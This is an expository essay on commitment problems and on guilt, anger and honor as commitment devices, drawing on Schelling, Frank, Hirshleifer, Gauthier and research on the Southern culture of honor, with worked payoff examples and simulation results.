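# Moral Emotions and Constrained Maximization as Commitment Devices

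## The commitment problem for agents that pursue outcomes

In game theory and economics, a commitment problem is the loss an agent suffers because others foresee that it will not carry out a promise or a threat once doing so would leave it worse off. A firm will find it hard to borrow if no court can make it repay. A country encourages its neighbors to make demands if they expect it to back down. Both would do better if they could bind themselves in advance. A commitment device is anything, inside or outside the agent, that makes it carry out an act that will later look unattractive.

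Early work on the problem dealt mostly with contracts, laws and bargaining tactics. In the 1980s it expanded to emotions and ethics. The economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer argued that feelings such as guilt and anger bind people to their promises and threats, and that this helps explain why people have such feelings. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, could serve the same purpose. His "constrained maximizers" keep fair agreements with others who do the same, even when they would gain by breaking them. Gauthier's argument does not depend on the agent being human, so it is also relevant to software that makes deals.

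The commitment problem arises for an outcome-seeking agent, one that chooses each act by its expected results for the agent's own goals. Those goals can be unselfish. An agent that cares only about famine relief will still break a promise whenever breaking it feeds more people. Because such an agent considers only the future effects of its acts, a past promise matters to it only if breaking that promise would have bad effects.

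### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the commitment problem is a two-player game. Each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below measure how well each player does by its own goals, counting everything it cares about. Your payoff comes first in each cell.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
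| **You defect** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 4 by cooperating and 6 by defecting. If the other player defects, you get 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Defecting gets you 2 more in either case, so you do not need to guess what the other player will do. The other player faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so you each get 2, although you would each have got 4 if you had both cooperated. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) point out in *When It's Good to Feel Bad* that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a game of this form, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

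All this applies to a one-shot game, where the players never meet again and no one else is watching. Repeating the game can change the answer, because each player can then make later cooperation depend on earlier cooperation.

Talking beforehand does not help by itself. You may promise to cooperate, but the promise doesn't change the payoffs in the table. Even if the other player believes you, their best reply is still to defect and take 6. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) makes the same point about promises in general, which carry little weight by themselves because the speaker can break them later.

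### A promise and a threat that nobody believes

The trouble is easier to see when the players move in turn. A lender and a borrower, for example, could face the same four payoffs. With no loan, each stays at 2. If the lender lends and the borrower repays, each gets 4. If the borrower keeps the money, the borrower gets 6 and the lender gets 0.

Before the loan, the borrower promises to repay. We can work out what the promise is worth by backward induction, which means starting at the last move and working back. At the last move, the borrower has the money and chooses between 4 from repaying and 6 from defaulting. An outcome-seeking borrower takes 6. The lender can predict this, so the lender compares 0 from lending with 2 from keeping the money, and does not lend. The borrower may have been sincere and would gladly have settled for 4, but sincerity when promising does not change the later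 choice. Because the borrower is free to default, the borrower ends up with 2 less than if the loan had been made and repaid.

Threats fail for the same reason. Suppose a farmer has sheep worth 3, and a neighbor is thinking of taking them. If the farmer attacked the neighbor after the theft, the farmer would lose another 5 through injuries and missed work, the neighbor would lose 8, and the sheep would still be gone. The farmer would lose 8 in total by attacking and only 3 by doing nothing, so an outcome-seeking farmer does nothing. The neighbor can predict this, and so expects to gain 3 by taking the sheep and nothing by leaving them. The neighbor therefore takes them, even if the farmer has threatened to attack.

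Some threats need no special backing. A homeowner who warns a burglar that she will call the police already has reason to call them. The hard case, as the economist Thomas Schelling put it in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), is the threat to do something one would have no incentive to do either before the event or after. Schelling also noticed that the more certain it is that someone would carry out such a threat, the less likely they are to have to. A farmer whom the neighbor knew to be vengeful would keep the sheep and never fight. Keeping a promise, by contrast, leaves the borrower with 4 instead of 6 every time. The loan also leaves both parties better off, while the threat, if it works, only settles who keeps the sheep.

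Both chains of reasoning assume that each side knows the other's payoffs and knows that the other will choose according to them. Commitment devices work by making one of those assumptions false or by changing the payoffs.

### Why fewer options can be worth more

An extra option can hurt a person when others act on their forecast of what that person will do, although it can't hurt someone alone, who can always decline to use it. Schelling's essay is about tactics that exploit this, essentially by giving up freedom voluntarily and irreversibly, since in a negotiation "freedom may be freedom to capitulate."

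His main example is a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows the true figure and holds out for more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. He no longer has to bluff, and the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale.

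The example also shows how such a device can fail. The seller may pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, or may commit first to $19,000. If both sides commit before learning of the other's commitment, there is no sale. For Schelling, a commitment that the other side cannot see or understand gives up flexibility needlessly, because all of its value lies in changing what the other side expects.

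A player who makes a binding promise gives up the power to cheat. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal right to be sued, which helps the corporation borrow because lenders would be reluctant to lend to a company that nobody could sue. In the lending example, suppose a court can fine a defaulting borrower 3. Default now yields 3 and repayment 4, so the borrower will repay, the lender lends, and each gets 4. Any fine above 2 would have the same effect. The borrower gains 2 by being open to a punishment that is never imposed. Because the lender moves first, a binding promise from the borrower alone is enough. In the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, both players must be able to make enforceable promises, as Schelling observed of a game with that structure.

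The farmer needs a stronger device, one that makes doing nothing after a theft worse than losing 5 by fighting. It must also commit the farmer to attack only if the neighbor steals. A farmer bound to attack regardless would not deter theft, because the neighbor would gain nothing by leaving the sheep alone.

### Devices outside the agent and inside it

External commitment devices change the consequences an agent faces if it backs out. Examples include contracts, collateral, penalties for early withdrawal from a retirement account, and the hostages that rulers once exchanged. Some devices remove the option of backing out altogether. Reed and DeScioli give the standard example of a general who burns the bridges behind the army so that the enemy can see that the army will not retreat.

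Commitment devices are often missing where people need them most. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise silence, but neither can make that promise binding. One solution is for the prisoner to commit a disgraceful act in front of the kidnapper, who can then use it for blackmail. In other cases, the courts that could enforce a promise may be absent or slow. Often nobody can check whether a promise was kept, as with an employee who agrees not to steal from inventory or a voter who sells a vote in a secret ballot.

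Here an internal device, such as a feeling or a settled disposition, has an advantage because it goes wherever the agent goes. In *How the Mind Works*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (1997) shows how closely an internal device can imitate an external one. He adapts Schelling's example of the buyer, replacing the house with a car and the bet with a public announcement. If everyone knows that the buyer could not bear the shame of going back on his word, the shame commits him just as the $5,000 did. In the same way, a borrower who would suffer guilt equivalent to a loss of 3 faces the same calculation as one who expects a fine of 3.

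But people can't inspect a conscience the way a lender can read a contract. Fessler and Quintelier therefore argue that commitments backed by external consequences send more reliable signals than those backed by feelings. Frank's answer begins with involuntary signs. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) wrote that a blush may embarrass a liar, but being known as a blusher can be a great advantage where trust matters. How well this works depends on whether others can spot a mimic, an agent that shows the signs of a constrained disposition without having it.

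Scholars also disagree about the word "device." Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, reserve it for actions that someone takes to make a commitment hold, such as an alcoholic taping a demotion letter to the liquor cabinet. They object that calling the shame itself a device splits one person into a strategist and a separate self who does the feeling. This objection is fair against anyone who claims that people choose their emotions strategically. It has less force against the evolutionary version of the theory, in which natural selection produced the feeling and no inner strategist is needed. Frank uses the word more broadly, to cover feelings too.

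### Guilt, shame, anger and honor

Guilt is distress about a particular thing one has done or failed to do. According to Rosenstock and O'Connor, the prospect of guilt keeps people from doing wrong, feeling it leads them to apologize and make amends, and expressing it leads others to punish them less and forgive them more. Only the prospect of guilt can guarantee a promise, because a guarantee has to take effect before the person acts.

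Shame is about the self and its standing. Landers and Sznycer (2022), in *The evolution of shame and its display*, treat it as a defense against being devalued by other people, and note that victims who know they did nothing wrong can feel it too. The defense also works in advance, when people anticipate shame before acting. They describe studies in the United States, India and Israel in which some participants rated how ashamed they would be of acts such as theft or infidelity, and others rated how badly they would think of a person who did them. The two sets of ratings matched closely, as they did in 15 small-scale societies. Because the cases were imagined, these results show that people can forecast disapproval, but not that the forecast stops them. On this theory, anticipated shame also shrinks with the odds of being found out. That would make it a poor guarantee that people will keep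 promises they can break in secret, where guilt should hold up better. Psychologists still disagree about how shame differs from guilt. Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, argue that shame involves judging oneself inadequate, while guilt involves judging oneself harmful.

Anger is the response to being cheated or treated as unimportant, and it brings a desire to punish or to extract better treatment. Pinker defines honor as the desire to avenge even minor trespasses and insults publicly. Honor is partly a feeling and partly a reputation, so it is both an internal and an external commitment device. Publicity matters because a readiness to retaliate deters only those who know about it.

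### Selection, and three separate questions

Selection is any process, whether biological, cultural, commercial or in training, that makes better-scoring traits more common. It favors a disposition when agents who have it score higher on average than the agents they compete with. The standard payoffs show that a disposition can fail this test even if the whole group would be better off if everyone had it. Suppose a share *p* of a population always cooperates, the rest always defect, and everyone is paired at random. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *p* and averages 4*p*. A defector averages 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 2. Defectors are ahead by 2 at every value of *p*, so they spread, and the average payoff falls from 4 toward 2. Any argument that selection favors a conscience has to drop one of these assumptions, most often the assumption that partners cannot tell the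 types apart.

That calculation doesn't include emotions. Rosenstock and O'Connor argue that if selection favors a behavior in a given environment, and an emotion causes that behavior in humans, then selection should favor the emotion there too. The inference is reasonable, but they acknowledge a limit. An organism can cooperate without feeling guilt, so this kind of model identifies conditions in which guilt would help but does not show that guilt was the only solution. An emotion also has several effects, and selection acts on their total. Guilt, for example, makes people punish themselves as well as keep their word.

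Writers on commitment often run together three questions that can have different answers.

Whether the disposition benefits an agent depends on how the agent does with and without it, given how others respond. A borrower gets 4 if lenders know they are honest and 2 if lenders know they are outcome-seeking. If lenders cannot tell the two apart, honesty brings no extra loans, and an honest borrower gets 2 less from each loan than an outcome-seeking one.

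Whether selection spreads a disposition to keep commitments depends on which other dispositions it competes with. Honest agents may do better than open opportunists but still lose ground to mimics, who appear honest, get the loan and then don't repay it. Selection also favors traits that produce more offspring, imitators or sales, whether or not those traits serve the agent's own goals. For example, a temper that deters thieves can spread even if it makes the people who have it miserable.

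Suppose a lender has already paid out because the borrower is visibly the kind of person who repays. Repaying now brings the borrower 4, and keeping the money brings 6. Gauthier holds that if it was rational to become such a person, it is rational to repay. His critics reply that a useful disposition can require an irrational act. A fine avoids this problem because it makes repaying the better choice at that moment, and strong enough guilt does the same. The dispute is sharpest when neither a penalty nor guilt backs the disposition. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, criticize the game theory in Frank's account and ask how much of his theory, if any, can survive once one rejects the model it rests on.

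## Guilt as a guarantee of promises

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that natural selection produced human guilt partly because guilt repairs relationships. He was studying reciprocal altruism, in which people who may not be related exchange favors over time. Someone who never returns a favor benefits without giving anything back, but may lose the partner for good if the partner finds out. Guilt pushes the cheat to make amends and behave better afterwards, which keeps a valuable exchange going. Trivers expected selection to favor fake guilt as well, since people who only look sorry can also win back a partner.

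On this account, much of guilt's effect comes after the wrong, between people who will deal with each other again. Robert Frank's argument extends to promises between people who may never meet again, or where one may never learn that the other cheated. In an example of Frank's, retold in the magazine Prospect, two friends consider opening a restaurant, with one cooking and the other keeping the books. The cook could overstate the cost of the food, and the bookkeeper could falsify the accounts. If each expects the other to cheat whenever it is safe, the restaurant never opens. Each needs a partner who would feel too bad to cheat, and a way to recognize one. Frank modeled this problem in his 1987 paper and developed the theory at length in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Hirshleifer made a parallel argument about anger and threats.

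### Guilt at the moment of temptation

Frank compares feelings to a tax. Guilt makes cheating less attractive but doesn't prevent it. A person with a conscience can still cheat but then feels bad about it, just as a hungry person can decide not to eat but then stays hungry.

From here on, the standard payoffs count only material results, and guilt is counted separately. Guilt equivalent to a loss of 3 outweighs the 2 that a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, but it would not stop someone who stood to gain 5. Frank accepts that a conscience guarantees promises only up to some size of temptation. He observes that most people think they know far more people who would return a lost $100 than a lost $1,000, and that someone who would return $1,000 without hesitation might still keep $50,000.

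Even without guilt, people often have a prudent reason to keep their word, because a cheat who gets caught loses future business. But people tend to discount later losses heavily. Suppose a borrower gains 2 today by defaulting and loses 3 next year when lenders turn him away. Defaulting leaves him worse off overall, but if he counts next year's losses at half their size, he compares 2 with 1.5 and defaults. Immediate guilt equivalent to a loss of only 1 would raise the total loss to 2.5 and reverse his decision. In a review titled *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Collins (2012) stresses that emotional constraints matter most for people who discount the future in this way.

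According to Collins, Frank argues that evolution produced guilt instead of more patience because evolution modifies whatever is already there. Collins offers a possible history, which he says may not be true. Strong impatience may have served people well before they lived in complex societies with many chances for repeated trade. Later it lost them partners, and guilt restrained it in social dealings while leaving it in place elsewhere. Collins also thinks Frank underestimates the role of plain calculation. People adjust their behavior to the chance of being caught, so some honesty can be explained without emotion.

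Emotion Researcher's *The Functions of Guilt* describes how people could come to feel guilt before they act. Someone who felt guilty after doing something learns to expect the feeling, and later the thought of doing it again can trigger an automatic reaction against it. The article cites a 2011 experiment by Chang, Smith, Dufwenberg and Sanfey, who found that brain systems associated with anticipating guilt were active while participants considered whether to act fairly or selfishly in an economic exchange game. Frank's theory requires this timing, but brain activity alone can't show how much guilt changed anyone's choice.

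### How a partner can recognize a conscience

A conscience that nobody else can detect only costs its owner money. Frank acknowledges that Schelling, Hirshleifer, Gauthier and others had already seen that a tendency to act against one's material interest can be profitable. But he says none of them had studied whether and how other people can notice this tendency.

He answers that feelings have physical symptoms. They alter a person's posture, breathing, voice, sweating, eye movements and facial tension. People control these symptoms poorly, so a partner can learn more from a blush than from a promise. Some of the symptoms may also be older than their use as signals. Reed and DeScioli note that Darwin explained emotional expressions mainly by their bodily functions, such as preparing the face to respond to challenges in the environment. If Darwin was right, the first people with a conscience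 could already have been recognizable by such symptoms.

Frank uses a thought experiment to persuade readers that they already believe something like this. You come home from a crowded concert and find that you have lost $1,000 in cash, in an envelope with your name on it. Can you think of someone, not a relative or your spouse, who would certainly return the money if they found it? Most people can. They can't have learned this from the person's record, because they would never have found out if the person had kept such an envelope before. They are judging the person's motives, and believe that he or she would feel terrible about keeping the money.

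The person who comes to mind is usually a close friend. Frank says this is because you have had more chances to observe a friend and because you expect a friend to feel a special loyalty to you. The second reason is a problem for a theory about strangers, although Frank says that most people also claim to know someone who would return the money to a stranger. He admits that such confidence can be misplaced. The exercise shows that readers who answer yes already accept his main premise, but it doesn't show that the premise is true.

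The judgments don't have to be very accurate to be useful. A rough estimate of character helps someone choose a business partner, just as a forecast of a 20 percent chance of rain helps someone plan a day outdoors. Frank later ran an experiment with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan to test how well strangers make such estimates.

Reed and DeScioli describe their own experiment on smiles. A camera recorded participants' faces as they talked freely before playing a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers then separated felt smiles, which involve a muscle around the eyes, from contrived ones. Players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, but this was true of contrived smiles as well as felt ones, which is a problem for the idea that a signal is reliable because it is hard to fake.

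Receiving smiles also did not reliably make players more cooperative, although some other experiments have found that it does. Reed and DeScioli suggest that the recipients may have doubted the smiles, or may have believed them and seen a chance to exploit a cooperator. The second possibility matters for Frank's theory because a visible conscience helps people find good partners but, in a simultaneous game, does not protect them from a partner without a conscience.

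### Three versions of Frank's model

Frank models selection in a population where cooperators have a conscience and defectors do not. The outcome depends on how easily people can tell the two types apart.

When nobody can tell cooperators from defectors, people pair up at random. As calculated earlier, defectors then earn 2 more than cooperators whatever the proportion of each, so conscience dies out.

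Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short teaching summary of the model, describes a case in which defectors are born with a letter D on their foreheads. Everyone can tell the two types apart at a glance, so cooperators deal only with each other and earn 4. Defectors have to deal with other defectors and earn 2, so they die out.

In the most realistic case, people can judge character, but only with some effort. Suppose that a cooperator can pay 1 to inspect potential partners, rejecting defectors until another cooperator turns up. This earns her 4 − 1, or 3. A cooperator who skips the inspection and deals with the first person she meets earns an average of 4*h*, where *h* is the share of cooperators in the population. The two approaches do equally well when 4*h* = 3, so *h* is 75 percent.

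Defectors earn 2 if every cooperator inspects, because they can deal only with each other. If no cooperator inspects, they average 4*h* + 2, as before. These are the payoffs at three values of *h*:

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator who inspects | Cooperator who trusts | Defector, if all cooperators inspect | Defector, if all cooperators trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
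| 90% | 3 | 3.6 | 2 | 5.6 |

When cooperators make up 50 percent of the population, inspecting pays better than trusting, so they inspect. They earn 3 while defectors earn 2, and the share of cooperators rises. At 90 percent, strangers are so likely to be honest that inspecting wastes money, so cooperators stop inspecting. Defectors then earn 5.6 against the cooperators' 3.6, and the share of cooperators falls. The population moves back toward 75 percent from either side.

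When cooperators make up 75 percent of the population, some inspect and others don't. If two thirds of them inspect, the trusting ones make up a quarter of the population. A defector then has a one in four chance of meeting a trusting cooperator and getting 6, and otherwise ends up with another defector and gets 2. That averages 3, the same as both kinds of cooperator earn.

This is why Frank expects a lasting mix of honest and dishonest people. If nobody cheated, nobody would bother to check, and the first cheats would do very well. If almost everyone cheated, the few honest people left would find it worth the trouble to seek each other out.

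The exact share of cooperators, *h*, depends on the cost of inspection, *c*. The population is in balance when 4*h* = 4 − *c*. A cost of 0.4 gives 90 percent cooperators, and a cost just under 2 gives slightly more than half. Above 2, cooperators who inspect earn less than defectors earn from each other, and conscience disappears. Up to that point, according to Living Economics, the harder it is to detect character, the more defectors a society will have.

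This result assumes that cooperators quickly adjust their caution to the current mix, and that one fee covers the whole search, however rare honest people are. Both assumptions favor conscience. If caution changed only through the slow spread of more cautious types, the population would keep circling around 75 percent. If each inspection cost 0.5 and only one stranger in ten had a conscience, finding a partner would cost 5 on average, more than the 4 the partnership is worth. At 0.5 per inspection, searching beats the defectors' payoff of 2 only if more than a quarter of strangers are honest. Conscience might therefore never spread when it is rare, even if it could survive once it was common.

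The model also shows a smaller material benefit from honesty than Frank's rhetoric suggests. He writes that moral behavior often brings material benefits to the people who practice it, and he hopes this will impress even hardened cynics. At the resting point, an honest person and a cheat each earn 3. This is more than the 2 each would earn in a population of defectors, but it gives the honest person no advantage over the cheat.

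### Why the signals must be hard to fake

So far, we have assumed that inspection always reveals a defector. Mimics, who are defectors that can pass inspection, could change the result. In the population where everyone can see who has a conscience, cooperators earn 4, but a lone mimic who passes as one of them earns 6. Mimics will spread unless faking the signs of a conscience lowers their payoff by more than 2, through effort or otherwise. If faking doesn't lower their payoff, people have to catch mimics more than half the time to stop them from spreading. A mimic who gets caught has to deal with defectors and earns 2, so a mimic with a fifty-fifty chance of being caught averages 4, the same as a cooperator.

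If perfect mimicry required no resources, the signs would stop being informative. Frank uses butterflies as an example. Monarchs taste bad, and predators learn to avoid their wing markings. Viceroys have similar markings and, according to Frank, get the same protection without having to produce a bad taste. (Biologists have since found that viceroys taste bad too, but some harmless species do copy unpleasant ones.) If copying the markings had required no time or resources, the copies would have multiplied until predators had no reason to avoid the pattern. Frank infers that perfect copying must be slow or require substantial resources when mimics and originals have coexisted for a long time. He adds that the bearers of the real trait have the advantage of moving first.

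He applies the same reasoning to people, arguing that if the signs of emotion had no value, we would have stopped relying on them long ago. That is some evidence that the signs carry information, but it doesn't show how much, and the calculation above shows that the amount matters. People might also keep reading faces because it helps them in other ways, such as noticing when a friend is frightened, even if faces were a poor guide to honesty in business.

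### Adopting a conscience for gain

If honest people attract better partners, a shrewd opportunist might decide to become honest. Frank examines this idea using the example of restaurant tips. A regular customer who tips well can expect good service next time. Frank calls that prudence, since it would make sense even for someone with no conscience. A traveler who tips at a restaurant in a distant town he will never visit again can't expect better service in return.

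Frank's explanation is that people have to practice honesty to keep it. Someone who skips the tip weakens the feelings that would keep him honest elsewhere. His future partners will never learn about the tip, but they may notice the change in him. So Frank thinks it may be impossible, or at least difficult, to seem honest without being honest. He says the idea changed his attitude to taxes. He still resents it when a plumber asks for cash, but he now regards paying his taxes as an investment in his honesty. He doesn't know whether the investment earns more than he could safely have kept from the government, though he thinks the evidence suggests it might.

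Treating honesty as an investment has a problem. One unpaid tip in a distant town can hardly do much damage to a person's character, so someone who tips only to protect his character can reasonably skip the tip tonight, and he can reason the same way tomorrow. If he never comes to feel bad about cheating, he won't show the signs that attract partners, however firmly he has resolved to be honest. *Passions Within Reason* opens with a version of this paradox, that in many situations people who consciously pursue their own interests fail to achieve them.

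In Frank's view, behavior shapes character as well as the reverse, so people can become prone to guilt through habit. A person may start being honest for the rewards and, after years of practice, find that he would feel terrible about cheating. By then the rewards are no longer what keeps him honest. Natural selection can produce guilt without anyone pursuing its rewards, because a feeling can be useful to people who don't know why they have it. Reed and DeScioli point out that disgust protected people from infection before anyone knew that microbes existed. Guilt could likewise attract partners for people who have never considered whether honesty benefits them.

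### Mimics who can fake cheaply

The theory is weakest for people who feel no guilt but can easily look trustworthy. Frank acknowledges that such people exist and gives the example of Hitler, who promised Neville Chamberlain in September 1938 that there would be no war if Czechoslovakia's borders were redrawn to meet his demands. Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face, yet had the impression of a man who kept his word.

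Frank replies that convincing liars do not necessarily come out ahead. Most people despise them and will go to some trouble to warn others, so even occasional exposure can do a liar serious harm. He also expects people to become more watchful when cheats do more damage. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes this as an argument about evolutionary investment, in which the ability to read others grows with the harm done by cheats. It notes that, by the same reasoning, the ability to manipulate others should grow with the rewards of successful cheating. The two abilities could stay evenly matched, or one could outpace the other, and Frank's reasoning does not guarantee that it would be the ability to read others.

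Collins, who admires the book, is troubled by the same point. He says faking emotion takes some effort, but seemingly not much, and many psychopaths manage to appear trustworthy. Perhaps cheats stay rare because faking brings them little benefit, but then it is hard to see why people trust the signs so much. Or perhaps cheats get caught too often and become known for it, in which case reputation explains much of what Frank attributes to visible emotion. Frank's point about warning others invites this objection, because warnings work through reputation. However, reputation can't explain everything Frank set out to explain. It doesn't explain why people are honest when cheating will never come to light, as with the lost envelope, and newcomers have no reputation yet. In those cases the theory needs signs that people can read and that mimics can't easily copy.

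Critics have doubted both that people can read each other's dispositions and that the signs are hard to fake. The game theorist Binmore (2006) lists the claim that people reliably reveal their dispositions through involuntary expressions among old arguments that he thought had been abandoned. Researchers later used evolutionary models to test whether guilt can survive when some people fake it. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, which defends a version of Frank's idea, finds that his work has played a surprisingly modest role in the scientific debate about how morality evolved.

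## Honor and anger as guarantees of threats

Anger can make threats credible, just as guilt makes promises credible. It makes people retaliate even when they lose more by doing so than they can recover, and others who know this may leave them alone. Jack Hirshleifer made this argument in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), which covers both threats and promises.

### Who has the last word

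Hirshleifer considers a game in which a selfish first mover acts, the second mover sees what she did and replies, and the game ends. If he also cares only about material gain, she can disregard whatever he promised or threatened. But if he feels grateful for a kindness and angry at a theft, he may prefer a reply that loses him money. If she can predict that reply, she has a selfish reason to treat him well, even if she neither shares his feelings nor cares about them.

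The farmer has sheep worth 3. If he attacked a thief, he would lose another 5 and the thief would lose 8. If a theft made him so angry that hurting the thief was worth 6 to him, he would attack, because 6 is more than 5. A neighbor who knows this expects to gain 3 from the sheep and lose 8 in the fight, so she doesn't steal. The farmer avoids a fight and ends up 3 better off than a calm man would.

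The neighbor doesn't need to be sure that the farmer would attack. If she puts the probability at *q*, she expects 3 − 8*q* from stealing, so she stays away whenever *q* is above 37.5 percent. This also protects calm farmers if she can't tell them from angry ones and enough farmers are angry.

When deterrence fails, an angry farmer loses 8 after each theft, while a calm one loses 3. Hirshleifer (1993), in *The Affections and the Passions*, adds that emotional people can survive in competition with self-interested ones only if they gain materially, however much they enjoy revenge. If thieves always rob a calm farmer, an angry farmer's temper has to prevent more than five eighths of thefts to leave him better off. At exactly five eighths, he loses 8 three times in eight, which averages 3, the calm farmer's loss.

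The 1993 paper separates passions such as anger and gratitude, which respond to what someone does, from affections, which are steady goodwill or ill will toward a particular person. Affections can also produce cooperation. Gary Becker had argued in 1974 that even a selfish child has reason to behave well toward a generous parent. If the parent always divides the family's money equally at the end, a child who grabs 2 at a cost of 6 to the parent shrinks the total by 4 and her own final share by 2. This works only if the parent moves last. King Lear gives his kingdom to his daughters first, so his love for them gives them no reason to treat him well afterward. Steady hatred of a neighbor doesn't deter him from stealing either, because he is hated whether or not he steals.

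### Threats that change expectations

More recent theory makes anger depend on what the victim expected. Battigalli (2025), in *Threats and Anger*, presents a model he developed with Martin Dufwenberg and Alec Smith in which aggression comes from frustration, the gap between the payoff a person expected and the best they can still get. In the simplest version, the value an angry person gets from hurting someone is the harm done, multiplied by the angry person's frustration and by a number for their temper.

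Suppose the farmer has a temper of 0.5. If he expected to keep his sheep, a theft frustrates him by 3, and doing 8 of harm to the thief is worth 0.5 × 3 × 8, or 12, to him. That is more than the 5 he loses by attacking, so he attacks. If he was sure the sheep would be stolen, he isn't frustrated and does nothing. Either expectation can sustain itself, because the farmer won't be angry enough to prevent a theft that both sides expect, but would fight over one that neither expects.

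Dufwenberg, Li and Smith argue in *Credible Threats* (2025) that a threat can work by changing expectations, a role that words lack in the standard analysis. A farmer who warns his neighbor not to steal, and expects her to listen, will be angrier if she steals, which gives her a reason to listen. Their experiment, which varied whether players could communicate beforehand, supports the theory. But anger in this model depends on expectations, whether or not they are fair, so someone who confidently expects his neighbors to pay him tribute will be angry when they refuse.

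### Honor and small wrongs

Pinker uses the film *Dr. Strangelove* to show why a deterrent has to be public. In the film, the Soviet Union has not yet told anyone about the doomsday machine it has built, which retaliates automatically.

Honor requires a man to respond publicly even to small wrongs, because his response shows others what he would do about large ones. The farmer loses 5 by fighting over an insult and wins nothing back. If the fight deters two later thefts by his neighbors, it saves him 6. A calm farmer who thought far enough ahead might start the same fight, so some violence over honor can be explained without emotion.

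The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen used this idea to explain violence among white men in the American South. *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) traces it to settlers from the herding regions on the fringes of Britain. Thieves can drive off a herd, and on the frontier the law was weak, corrupt or far away. In a handbook chapter on honor, Uskul, Cross and colleagues (2024) write that men in such places needed a reputation for toughness so that nobody would consider stealing from them.

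Several patterns fit this account. According to Cohen and colleagues, white men in the South have a higher homicide rate than those in the North for killings that arise from arguments or conflicts, but not for killings during a robbery or burglary. In surveys, southern white men approved more of violence to protect a home or answer an insult, but no more of violence in general. *Revisiting the southern culture of violence* (2007) finds more argument-related homicide among whites in rural counties with more southern-born whites, even outside the South, which suggests that people carry the custom with them. In *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*, Cao, Enke and colleagues find that descendants of herders worldwide have more armed conflicts, especially ones motivated by retaliation, and put more emphasis on revenge in surveys and folklore. However, a comparison of national homicide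 rates published in 2013 found little support for an effect of herding.

### The insult experiments

The 1996 paper by Cohen and colleagues reports three experiments with white male students at the University of Michigan. They counted students as southern if they had lived in the South for at least six years. In the insult group, a man working for the researchers bumped into each student in a narrow hallway and called him an "asshole." The control group walked down the hallway without being bumped.

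In the first experiment, 83 students each wrote an ending to a story about a man who keeps making passes at another man's fiancée. In the second, the researchers measured hormones in the saliva of 173 students before and after the insult. In the third, with 148 students, a man 6 feet 3 inches tall and weighing 250 pounds walked straight at each student down a hallway too narrow for both, and the researchers recorded how close the student came before giving way.

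| | Insulted southerners | Other southerners | Insulted northerners | Other northerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrote a violent ending** | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| **Rise in cortisol (stress)** | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| **Rise in testosterone** | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| **Distance when giving way** | 37 inches | 108 inches | 59 inches | 75 inches |

Southerners who were insulted in front of a witness also guessed that the witness thought them less manly. Their opinion of their own manliness didn't change, which fits the idea that honor is about reputation. Yet private insults provoked as much aggression as public ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that being insulted in front of strangers was too weak a test of publicity. The insult may instead have caused anger that doesn't depend on who is watching, as one would expect of an internal commitment device. The hallway result is also odd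 as retaliation, because the large man hadn't delivered the insult and deterrence requires a response aimed at the wrongdoer.

The findings are less solid than textbooks suggest. Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019) points out that insulted southerners did not look significantly angrier than insulted northerners, that the hormone results only just reached statistical significance, and that several other measures, such as willingness to accept electric shocks as a show of toughness, showed no effect. It describes only the hallway result as statistically clear and reports no known attempts to repeat the experiments. Southerners were also a minority at Michigan, which could have made them more sensitive. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this but note that surveys and homicide records support the same conclusion. Those records are better evidence for a culture of honor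 than the experiments are, although they can't show what anyone felt.

### A simulated culture of honor

Retaliation that deters thieves may still be too costly to survive. Nowak and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures*, tested this with a computer simulation of 10,000 agents, each connected to 48 neighbors and, on average, one distant agent. The agents began in equal numbers with four strategies:

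- Aggressive agents attack those who seem weaker.
- Honor agents always fight back, even against a stronger attacker.
- Rational agents fight back if they think they are stronger and otherwise surrender.
- Interest agents call the police.

Every agent has a hidden strength and a reputation that others can see. Fighting drains strength, even for the winner, and an agent whose strength falls too low dies. Its replacement usually copies the strategy of one of its contacts. An agent's reputation improves when it stands up to an attacker, even if it loses the fight, and suffers when it surrenders or calls the police. The researchers varied how often the police responded effectively and how much strength an agent needed to survive.

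Honor agents survived when policing was weak, even in harsh environments. Once the police were effective more than half the time, few honor agents remained. Aggressive agents survived under the same conditions as honor agents, while interest agents and rational agents dominated where policing was strong.

With weak policing, the simulated population went through cycles. Aggressive agents spread first, and honor agents then multiplied and nearly eliminated them. With few aggressive agents left, honor became an unnecessary burden, so rational agents, who avoid fights they would lose, replaced the honor agents. The aggressive agents then returned to prey on the rational ones. When the researchers removed honor agents, aggressive agents took over wherever policing was weak. When they fixed every honor agent's reputation at its starting level, honor agents almost disappeared, and aggressive agents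 took over again.

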